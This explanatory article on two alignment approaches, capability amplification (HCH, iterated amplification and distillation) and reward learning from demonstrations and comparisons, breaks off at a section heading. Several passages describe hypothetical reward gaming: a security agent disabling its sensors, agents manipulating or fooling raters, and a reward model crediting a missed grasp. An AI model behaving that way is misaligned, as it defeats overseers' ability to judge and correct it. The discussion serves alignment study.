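# Capability amplification and reward learning as two routes to aligned powerful agents

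## The problem of training an agent to do what its supervisors cannot judge

Capability amplification and reward learning are two approaches to training artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outperform the people who supervise them. In capability amplification, a person works on a hard problem with the help of many copies of a weaker AI system, and a new system learns from the result. In reward learning, a program infers what people want from their behaviour or judgments, and developers then train a system to achieve as much of it as possible. Both belong to AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and both address the same problem. Developers train AI systems by correcting or scoring their behaviour, but on some of the tasks where a very capable system would be most useful, nobody may be able to tell good performance from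 bad.

### Policies and training signals

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes something and then acts, and its policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. A chess program's policy takes in a position and outputs a move, and a chatbot's policy takes in the conversation so far and outputs a reply. Developers start with a neural network that behaves more or less at random, instead of writing the policy by hand, and repeatedly adjust it toward behaviour that some measure, called the training signal, rates as better. Without this signal there is no basis for adjusting the network, and a signal that rates the wrong behaviour highly will train the network toward that behaviour.

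Imitation learning trains an agent on examples of the right behaviour. For instance, a person steers a robot arm to a cup by remote control, and training brings the robot's own movements closer to the person's. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a number that the agent receives after it acts. A program learning a video game tries many moves, and training makes the moves that led to higher scores more likely. An agent that copies people has no obvious way to become much better than they are. An agent trained on reward can keep raising its score after it has surpassed everyone who might have taught it, but a person or program has to produce that score.

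### Where the signal comes from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, sorts tasks by who or what can supply the training signal. For some tasks, a program can supply it. OpenAI's short announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), gives the examples of scoring a game of Go and checking whether a set of numbers is in order.

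Most useful tasks have no such test, but a person can often help by demonstrating the task, as people do when they label photographs, or by judging the agent's attempts. Most passengers can tell whether a car drives well, even though no simple formula measures it. Judging also tends to be easier than doing. Someone who cannot cook can still pick the better of two soups, so an agent that learns from those verdicts may become a better cook than its judge, though it can improve this way only as long as the judge can taste the difference.

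Christiano and his co-authors describe some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot perform these tasks, or take in enough of what the agent sees to judge how well it performs them. Outcomes provide some evidence, such as several years of economic growth for an economic policy or the long-term health of a transit system for its design. But training needs many corrections soon, and in their transit example each new piece of data arrives ten years late.

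The same paper crosses these sources of the signal with two kinds of learning and puts an example in each cell:

| | A program can give the signal | A person can give the signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning (from correct answers) | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning (from reward) | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

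In 2018, most machine learning used either human labels or a reward scripted by a programmer. Reinforcement learning from human judgments was only starting, though chatbot developers now use it routinely. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for training agents on tasks that humans cannot judge.

The overseer is whoever supplies the signal, whether a person working alone or a person with AI helpers. A teacher who marks an essay is its overseer. If she first has an AI system check every reference, she is still the overseer, but she can catch errors she would have missed alone. What is beyond human scale therefore depends on the help the overseer has, and capability amplification relies on using such help to extend what the overseer can judge.

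### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers who cannot measure what they want usually measure a proxy, something related that they can measure. For example, a hospital may track waiting times because it has no direct measure of good care. This may work tolerably until managers start to reward short waits, since staff can then hit the target by rushing patients through. This is Goodhart's law, which Christiano and his co-authors give in its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

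People come to trust a proxy because it has matched what they care about across the range of behaviour they have seen so far. Training then searches well outside that range and selects for the proxy alone. Suppose a company rewards a network-security agent for a low count of alarms. The agent can lower the count by stopping attacks or by switching off the sensors, which is easier and earns at least as much reward.

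The paper's example is user satisfaction. It is easy to collect and may be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, which is very hard to assess. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The authors think that such failures could lead to systemic crashes at large scale.

A weak agent may be able to get high ratings only by being helpful, because it cannot fool anybody. A stronger agent trained on the same ratings may also be able to get them by fooling its raters. So a proxy that worked for one system can fail for its successor, and the failure won't show in the ratings, which go up either way. Human judgment can fail as a proxy in the same way. Once an overseer can no longer follow the work, she approves what looks good to her, whether or not it is good, and training on her approval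 rewards the agent for producing it.

### Aligned and capable

A system can fail its operator because it cannot do what the operator wants, or because it is trying to do something else. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, so only the second kind of failure is a failure of alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property.

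Christiano's example is an assistant that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned, and correcting its false belief would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Aligned assistants can also misread an instruction or overlook a harmful side effect. Christiano adds that an aligned assistant may build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one, a possibility that matters a good deal for what follows.

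The opposite combination is more worrying. The security agent that switches off its sensors may be extremely competent, and making it more so would only help it hide the attacks better.

Christiano himself calls the definition extremely imprecise. Nobody has settled what it means for a machine-learning system to have a motive, and he warns against inferring that motive from the system's training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, he points out, but it would be wrong to conclude that people try to maximise it. He finds "what the operator wants" even harder to define.

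The definition does not settle a borderline case in reward learning, in which an agent infers its objective from human behaviour using poor assumptions about how people behave, and arrives at an objective that no human holds. The agent could be described as trying to do what people want and being badly mistaken, or as pursuing something unrelated to what people want. The damage would be the same either way. Other researchers have objected that, under this definition, urgent problems such as helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation count as mere competence rather than alignment.

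These complaints are fair, and they limit the value of a proof of alignment, because a system could stay aligned and still cause a disaster by mistake. But the narrow definition is useful for comparing the two routes. People who train one AI system with the help of another hope that the later system will be more capable but have the same motives, and examining that hope requires separate terms for capability and motives.

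### The two routes and where the contrast comes from

Capability amplification strengthens the overseer. It starts with an agent that is already trusted but too weak to do the task. A person uses many copies of it, each working on part of the problem, to reach a better answer than any one copy could give, and the next agent learns from that answer. No one writes down the goal, which Christiano and colleagues describe as implicit in how the person coordinates the copies, for example in how she weighs a transit plan's cost against the number of people it serves. The agent is supposed to learn the goal and the skill together.

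Reward learning separates the goal from the agent that pursues it. A program infers an objective from demonstrations, comparisons or ratings, and a capable agent then trains to maximise it. Where people cannot judge the agent's behaviour directly, the inferred objective has to generalise from cases they could judge to cases they could not. This approach is attractive because the agent need not resemble its teachers and can find any behaviour that scores well. This freedom also exposes it to Goodhart's law, because the inferred objective is still a proxy for what people want.

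Christiano drew the contrast in an October 2016 essay that set out capability amplification as a research problem. He was looking for a way to define the goals of powerful AI systems, and he first considered the obvious candidates. Imitating humans would not be enough, because people want such systems to improve on human abilities. Taking actions that look good to humans would not be enough either, because people also want the systems to improve on human judgment. Simple goals, such as minimizing the chance that a bridge falls down, leave out nearly everything else people care about. Fully specifying human goals would be a massive project, and many of the consequences people care about take years or decades to arrive, too late to use for training.

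He suggested that it might be enough to define a transformation that turns any policy into a better one, and to apply it repeatedly, without having to say what a good policy is. A new policy counts as better if people are at least as happy with it as with the old one in any situation they think might arise. He saw this as easier in two ways than the full problem of building an AI system that does the right thing. The transformation starts from a policy that is only slightly weaker, and the improved policy can be extremely slow and expensive to run.

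He named inverse reinforcement learning, the form of reward learning that infers an objective from observed behaviour, as the most plausible alternative. He thought it still faced hard philosophical problems and in practice would probably have to be combined with something like capability amplification. He also expected to use amplification together with reinforcement learning and with work on designing good rewards. From the start, then, the two approaches were different ways of specifying the goal, and a working system might well use both.

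He wasn't confident in his own proposal either. He acknowledged that capability amplification might only restate the original alignment problem, and he thought it was a poor topic for machine-learning researchers and better suited to people with a philosophical bent. Two years later he co-authored the first experiments.

### Systems that help to train their successors

Recursion here means that each system helps to train the next. A person with copies of the first agent, A₀, oversees the training of A₁, a person with copies of A₁ oversees the training of A₂, and so on. Capability amplification is recursive by design, while reward learning becomes recursive once people use trained agents to help them judge the next agent's behaviour. After a few rounds, people may be unable to check the newest system without relying on the one before it, so a fault in one generation can affect the training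 of the next.

This was a thought experiment when Christiano wrote in 2016, but AI companies now use their systems in much of the work of building new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which Amodei now heads, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with an index of how much of its research and development AI performs. By the company's own count, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of that work as of August (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026), up from below 1 per cent in February (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026). On the index, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people overseeing it. Anthropic does not claim full autonomy in any part of the work it measured, and it acknowledges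 the risk in using AI systems to rate work that AI systems did.

The index covers research and development as a whole, so Claude's share in supplying training signals could be larger or smaller than 26 per cent. METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risk, examined Anthropic's internal work for 11 weeks and reached a similar conclusion about the general trend. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control. Outsiders can verify little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D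 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's figures on supervision show that people already review only a small part of what its agents do. Its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August. According to Business Today, one automated system screened the agents' actions before they took effect, another reviewed their activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached a human reviewer.

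## Capability amplification: building a stronger agent by delegation

### Better answers from the same agent

Capability amplification uses a policy A to implement a better policy, A⁺. In Christiano's 2016 formulation, A takes one second to run and the process that implements A⁺ has a day, long enough to call A 86,400 times in a row, or far more often if copies run in parallel. People can also do some of the thinking themselves and use any other tools they have.

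His example is a question-answering system with a twenty-second time limit. Someone wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. She asks A, which replies "I don't know." She then asks how to quantify solubility, and A answers that she can measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A⁺'s answer is defined as whatever she concludes within the time limit. A could supply every fact she needed, but she had to work out which facts to ask for and how to combine them.

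Copies of A can also take over her role. In the simplest scheme Christiano sketches, one copy writes a hint and another acts after reading it, so the pair has twice as long to think as a single copy. In a more flexible scheme, a leading copy creates helpers and asks them questions. If the helpers can create their own helpers and send each other pointers to further agents, a copy can pass on far more material than it could read itself. The most general scheme adds an external memory on which any agent can run programs.

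### What repeated amplification can reach

One round of amplification produces a better policy that takes a day to run. To go further, developers need a fast policy that captures some of the improvement, so that they can amplify that one too. Christiano therefore considers a class of policies that run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C in this class is reachable from A if there is a chain of efficient policies

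A = B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ = C

in which every link satisfies Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁. The symbol ⪰ means that people are at least as happy with the policy on the left as with the one on the right, in any situation they think might arise. Each new policy can thus be as good as the amplified version of its predecessor, but no better.

The natural starting point is the trivial policy ∅, which does nothing regardless of what it observes. Since ∅ is no help, ∅⁺ is just a person working alone. An ideal procedure would make every efficient policy reachable from ∅.

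Readers of the essay raised problems with these definitions. One policy may do better than another in some situations and worse in others, so neither ranks above the other. A policy that looks worse may also respond better to amplification, so the best sequence of policies may include some that look unpromising, and the definition doesn't help anyone find them. Another reader doubted that starting from a slightly weaker policy makes the problem much easier. If people could easily improve any weak policy, they could start with a random neural network and repeat the improvement until they had solved the whole problem. On this view, most of the advantage must come from the generous allowance of time and computation, or from starting with something already fairly good, such as a person thinking for a short while.

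An obstruction divides the efficient policies into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as one in the higher group. No chain of amplification steps can therefore get from the lower group to the higher one. Whenever a policy is unreachable, some obstruction is the reason. Christiano suggests searching both for obstructions and for amplification procedures that overcome them.

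He constructs one obstruction in a toy model. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn f's value for a string is to read her the string, at one bit per second, and hear her answer. If amplification lasts N seconds, nobody can read her a string longer than N bits, or 86,400 bits if the limit is one day. If the starting policy contains information about f only for strings up to that length, so does the amplified policy, because neither the calls to the starting policy nor the person's own contributions can add information about longer strings. More rounds of amplification therefore never reveal the value of f for a string of N + 1 bits.

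How much this matters depends on what f stands for. If f is only noise, any other noise would work as well. It might instead encode what the person values, which could take her years of reflection to work out. Christiano thinks an agent could cope without knowing those values in full, because it could still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control and keep up with their competitors. He concedes that such an agent would have only a crude idea of what counts as terrible, so it would have to be very cautious or risk doing terrible things. One reader replied that human control may mean little once computers think much faster than people. The worst case for amplification is that f encodes knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival agent with that knowledge could outcompete the amplified one.

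Christiano's other hard case, which is closer to real work, is to write a very good textbook on general relativity using only copies of one person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day. A day may be too short for her to learn relativity, however she is taught. The copies would then have to write the book without any of them understanding its subject, and that understanding would be spread across many copies, each writing or checking a small part.

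Mathematical proof gives some reason for hope, since it breaks a hard problem into many simple steps, and a person can check that each step follows from the last without understanding the theorem. But explaining a theory to a student seems to require someone who sees what the student has missed. Christiano neither solves the textbook problem nor proves it unsolvable, so it is only a suspected obstruction, unlike the random function, which is a proven one. The textbook problem is more worrying, though, because many of the tasks people want powerful AI systems to do involve concepts that take longer than a day to learn.

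### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano worked out what happens when amplification is repeated indefinitely. Let H stand for a person together with all her tools other than A. The first round, ∅⁺, is H alone. The second, ∅⁺⁺, is H with access to ∅⁺, meaning a person who can consult people who work alone. In the third round she can consult people who have assistants. At every stage, we can replace the AI system in the description with the people whose work it stands for, until only copies of H remain. The number of copies grows exponentially. If everyone consults two helpers, ten rounds require 1,023 copies of H and thirty rounds require more than a billion.

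Under what Christiano calls simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged. This limit is very similar to HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which he defined in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016). He imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

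The commenter cousin_it raised one of them. Many different machines might satisfy the definition, and some might be strange. For instance, if Hugh passes every question to the machine and repeats its reply, any reply is consistent with the definition. Building the hierarchy up from ∅ avoids this ambiguity, because each level has a definite answer before the next level consults it. In the example, Hugh would never get an answer.

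HCH matters because it sets the limit of the approach. If an unlimited hierarchy of copies of H cannot do something, no number of amplification rounds will produce a policy that can. The question raised by the relativity textbook example is therefore about what HCH can do.

In principle, short conversations between limited workers can add up to an enormous computation, which suggests that the hierarchy itself doesn't tightly limit what amplification can achieve. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that, in an idealised model, amplification with a plain version of HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An earlier proof by the same author reached only PSPACE, a class that is defined by a limit on memory and is thought to be smaller. The model assumes that the human can carry out any reasonably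 fast algorithm without error and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the proof doesn't show how to split up a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

### Distillation and AlphaGo Zero

Nobody can employ a billion copies of Hugh, so developers train a fast model to give the answers that the slow process would have given. This step is called distillation. They then amplify the fast model and train another on the result. Alternating the two steps is called iterated amplification. Any system it produces can be only as capable as its underlying learning method allows.

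*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) had already shown how strong a program can become at the board game Go through such an alternation. It describes a system from the AI company DeepMind that starts with an untrained neural network and learns by playing against itself. To choose a move, the system combines the network with a search through possible continuations of the game, which usually finds stronger moves than the network alone would. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the eventual winner, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion.

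In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for his own scheme, with the network as the weak policy and the search as the amplification. *fig's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that Christiano wrongly describes the search as playing a game through to see who wins. The search in earlier versions of AlphaGo did this, but AlphaGo Zero's search stops partway and relies on the network's estimate of the position. The analogy still holds, because the search improves on the network and the network learns from the search.

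The more general method is expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They call the slow search the expert and the fast network the apprentice. In their account, the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the next apprentice captures. Amplification has to create the lead and distillation has to keep most of it, because the agent stops improving if distillation loses as much as amplification gains.

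Unlike the tasks that motivated Christiano, every game of Go has a winner. Even a game between two players who move at random produces a result that does not depend on anyone's judgment. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and he gave this as part of the reason for running experiments. AlexMennen (2018) raised a separate problem with the comparison in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. People tend to judge a Go program only by how well it plays, without distinguishing its capability from its alignment. The success of AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence that alternating the two steps can build capability, but it leaves open whether a system that delegates to aligned agents is itself aligned.

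### The training loop of 2018

The experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018 removed the outside standard. Their agent A answers questions, and an overseer H answers harder ones by delegating parts of them to copies of A. Because people's time is expensive, they also trained a model, H′, to imitate what the overseer does. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program draws a question from a pool. H thinks of a useful subquestion, A answers it, and after a fixed number of such exchanges H gives a final answer. The program records every step.
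2. Training adjusts H′ to predict H's decisions in these records, both the subquestions and the final answers.
3. The program draws more questions, and H′ answers them with the help of A, in place of H. The program stores each question with its answer.
4. Training adjusts A to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first A answers randomly and gives the overseer no useful help. But she can answer the simplest questions herself, and A learns to copy those answers. With A's help on simple questions, she can then answer slightly harder ones, which A also learns. The overseer working with copies of A stays slightly more capable than A alone. Because A keeps changing, H′ sees new kinds of subanswers and has to keep learning too. To steady the process, the researchers had H′ consult an average of A's recent versions instead of the latest one.

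If all goes well, A comes to approximate the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it need not work the way such a team would. The subquestions serve only to generate training data, and each round uses a single level of delegation. A can find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. Such shortcuts matter because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces is often a very inefficient way to solve it.

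The overseer also doesn't have to see the whole problem. A question might be about a hundred-page design document, which A processes in full while H looks up small parts as she needs them. However, the pool of questions must be broad enough to include the ones people care about and all the subquestions that come up in answering them, since A will be unreliable on any kind of question it wasn't trained on.

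### A worked example

The simplest of the five tasks in the experiment is permutation powering. A permutation σ is a rule that shuffles a set of items by sending each item to a place of its own. The agent has to say where an item ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). The overseer can look up a single application, and she splits larger powers in half:

- for an even power, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
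- for an odd power, σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose that σ moves 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, and the overseer wants to know where 1 ends up after 13 applications. Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, she can apply σ⁶ twice and then σ once. She asks A for σ⁶(1) and gets 4, asks for σ⁶(4) and gets 6, then looks up σ(6) and gets the answer, 2.

This only works if A can already compute 6th powers. It learned them from earlier examples, in which the overseer applied the 3rd power twice. For instance, σ³(1) is 2 and σ³(2) is 4, so σ⁶(1) is 4. The overseer can find 3rd powers with three lookups, without help from A. A therefore has to learn 3rd powers before it can help with 6th powers, and 6th powers before it can help with the 13th.

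Distillation reduces the number of steps. Once A can give 6th powers directly, the 13th power takes two calls to A and one lookup, and after further training A can give the 13th power directly too. Without distillation, following the rule all the way down would take 13 lookups, as many as applying σ one step at a time.

Errors at one level also cause errors at the next. If A is right about 6th powers 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, both answers the overseer needs will be right only about 90 per cent of the time. Christiano and his co-authors observed this effect. At each level, the overseer with A's help was slightly less accurate than A alone at the level below, and A was always less accurate than the assisted overseer it was imitating. The losses were small enough that A still mastered the task.

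### What the experiment found

The other four tasks have the same character. Each gives the agent a body of data and a question that an ordinary computer program could answer. The researchers began with small instances and raised the size from 8 to 64 as the agent's accuracy improved. A hand-coded procedure played the part of H, and they counted how often the training called on it:

| Task | What the agent has to find | Calls to the decomposition procedure |
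|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label on the cluster of points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance from one point in a network to another | 24,000 |

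For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning. Because that model was given the correct answers, they did not expect iterated amplification to beat it. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because it had to produce its own answers before it could learn from them.

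Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, compared with the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table. A trained on many more examples than that, which H′ and A generated together. The system needed less outside input because learning how to split a problem is much easier than learning how to solve it. That is encouraging if the input has to come from a person paid by the hour. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, because imitating a person who splits up a messy problem might take a high-quality language model.

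No human took part in the experiment, so it provides no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real-world problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they can. OpenAI said at the time that using people would introduce complications and that it planned to do so later. The tasks also had known answers, which made success easy to measure, but the intended applications would not have them. The overseer's lookups were always correct, and the researchers could choose a pool of questions that covered every subquestion in advance. The experiment did show that the loop can be stable and reasonably efficient when the target keeps moving and no outside measure corrects it. There had been real doubt about this, given how much AlphaGo Zero gained from having a winner at the end of each game.

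### A goal that nobody writes down

The agent in these experiments never saw a correct answer or a score, so the method of splitting the problem and combining the answers determined what it learned. If the programmer had forgotten the extra step for odd powers, the overseer would have applied σ only twice for a 3rd power, four times for a 6th and eight times for a 13th. A would have learned to give those wrong answers, and the training would have gone just as smoothly. An outsider could catch the mistake only by comparing the answers with the correct ones, which is possible for permutations but not for tasks beyond human scale.

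Christiano and his co-authors use the design of a public transit system to show how the same approach could work for a goal that people can't express as a formula. The overseer has to compare two designs. She might ask one copy of A which design is more useful, another which is cheaper and less disruptive overall, and a third what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions can be split further. To compare usefulness, she or a copy of A would identify which groups of riders each design serves well or badly, forecast how many people will travel, and estimate waiting times and breakdowns. The second question covers the price of building and maintaining the system, disruption during construction, and the effect on the landscape.

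Many of these subquestions are factual, and two overseers should get the same answers to them. Combining the answers also takes value judgments. Suppose that one design is cheaper and the other reaches a poor suburb that has no other transport. The forecasts don't determine how much the suburb should count, or how to trade a cost today against a cost in thirty years. The overseer makes these judgments when she chooses a design, and she has already partly made them by choosing to ask about the suburb. Training A on her decisions teaches it to weigh these things as she does, as well as to forecast. The researchers hope that A will eventually help with the weighing too.

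The overseer's omissions also become part of A's goal. If neither she nor any copy thinks to ask about wheelchair access, A will learn to compare designs without considering it. In the toy tasks, one hand-written rule completely determined the right answer, so those results provide little evidence of how well training preserves such judgments.

The approach also assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of A to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement does not have to be large. If ten copies working together are only 10 per cent better than one, A can still learn from them, and further rounds can build on that gain. The copies can work one after another, so the task does not have to divide into parts that run at the same time. They should also have no competing interests, because training rewards them only for solving the problem they are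 given.

Human organisations often outperform individuals despite such difficulties, and the researchers take this as support for their assumption. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because organisations employ people who have spent years learning their trade, while the workers in Christiano's textbook example have a day each. A transit authority can also ask its engineers to judge a whole design. In OpenAI's example, someone has to break down the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and keep going until the question is whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. Dividing the problem into servers and routers is easy, but an attack that shows up only in the pattern across thousands of harmless-looking lines would be much harder to find this way. It will take experiments with human participants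 to find out whether people can make such divisions well enough.

### Amplifying language models

Since 2018, researchers have applied the alternation of slow and fast thinking to large language models, which can already split up a question in plain English. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), a model writes several short drafts of a solution, condenses them into a summary and uses the summary to write an improved solution. At the same limit on sequential computation, this scored 11 per cent higher than a single long attempt on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 9 per cent higher on the 2025 edition. Training the model on the whole procedure added about 5 per cent more. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on expert iteration, in which search improves the current decision and training carries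 the improvement over to later ones.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how developers could amplify a language model by letting it think for longer, distil the result into the model, and repeat. The model might improve a very long way before the gains level off, and each round might take much less time than training a new model from scratch. The essay considers this a plausible route to rapid AI progress and warns that outsiders might know less about the best current models as a result.

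The loop can thus build capability whether or not anyone uses it for alignment. The mathematics experiments in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* also kept the outside standard that Christiano and his co-authors had removed, since a program can check the final answer to a competition problem and reward the model for a correct one.

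## Reward learning: inferring an objective and maximising it

A program can check answers to competition mathematics problems, but it is much less clear how to score a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reward learning, developers therefore train a model to supply the reward, using people's behaviour or judgments as training data.

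### What to achieve and how to achieve it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the training of an agent into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. The user's feedback trains a reward model, a neural network that scores the agent's behaviour. The agent learns to get high scores through reinforcement learning. The reward model and the agent usually train at the same time, so the user judges the agent's current behaviour.

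This division spares the user the hardest part of teaching, which is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to an outcome. Someone who loses a game of Go after 200 moves may have no idea which move lost it. A teacher who corrects an agent's individual moves has to work this out, but a user who judges only outcomes can leave it to reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that lead to high reward. The agent can also discover solutions its user would never have suggested. Leike and his co-authors give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour.

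Separating the reward model from the agent also has practical benefits. An agent may need weeks of play to learn a video game, and the reward model can score all of it after a person has judged a small sample. Developers can later pair the same reward model with a more capable agent. They can also check each part separately for faults. If a robot keeps dropping eggs, either the reward model gives dropped eggs high scores or the robot hasn't learned to hold them, and developers can tell which by looking at the scores.

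### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in a 2000 paper, looks for a reward function that would explain a given behaviour.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual framework. In state s a person takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance. She tries to make the expected value of

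r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, so rewards count for less the later they arrive. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what she can expect afterwards.

People don't always choose the best action, so a common assumption is that they choose better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

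Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s, and the sum runs over all the available actions. A program searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Comparing two actions gives

log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

so choices reveal only how much more one action is worth than another.

Economists use almost the same mathematics, and one of Rawat and Rust's examples shows how a reward function can help predict behaviour in conditions that past records don't cover. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for past sales to show what a cut would do. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated how the same people would respond to other rates, which a program that merely copied Danish car buyers could not have predicted.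 They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off while raising more revenue and reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

The largest published real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

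Some tasks are hard for people to demonstrate, such as moving a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. Demonstrating can also be an inefficient way to communicate. As Leike and colleagues observe, asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days and hoping that a robot infers the request.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model from 2016, treats the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only she knows what it is, so she may act partly to teach the robot. Leike and his co-authors object that people are often unaware of some of their preferences, and that someone who did know her reward function could give it to the agent directly. The designers also have to specify a prior, an initial estimate of how likely each possible reward function is, instead of the reward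 function itself.

### Learning from comparisons

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviour instead of demonstrating it. As an agent practised a task, a program picked two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person watched both and marked one as better, rated them equally good, or said she couldn't compare them. Training fitted the reward model to these judgments while the agent learned to increase the reward it predicted. The program then picked new clips from the agent's new behaviour.

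The reward model scores each moment of a clip. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with the two clips as the available actions. If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If the first clip leads by 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent, and a lead of 4 gives about 98 per cent. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

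The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. With a lead of 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if she picks the first clip and 2.13 if she picks the second, so the reward model changes most when it gave her choice a low probability. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random. This lowers the probability of the first clip from 88 per cent to about 84, and no lead can raise it above 95.

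The contractors who judged the agents' behaviour read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. With at most five hours of human feedback per task, covering less than 1 per cent of what they did, agents learned most of the Atari video games and simulated robotics tasks in the study without seeing the true score. On some tasks they did better than agents trained on the true score, possibly because human judgments gave more useful guidance along the way. From about an hour of comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula.

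The method also works with text, where people compare two replies to the same question instead of two clips. In both cases, though, the formula treats human error as random. If a camera angle makes a missed grasp look successful, most viewers will make the same mistake, and more comparisons will only reinforce the high reward that the model gives to missing.

### The identification problem

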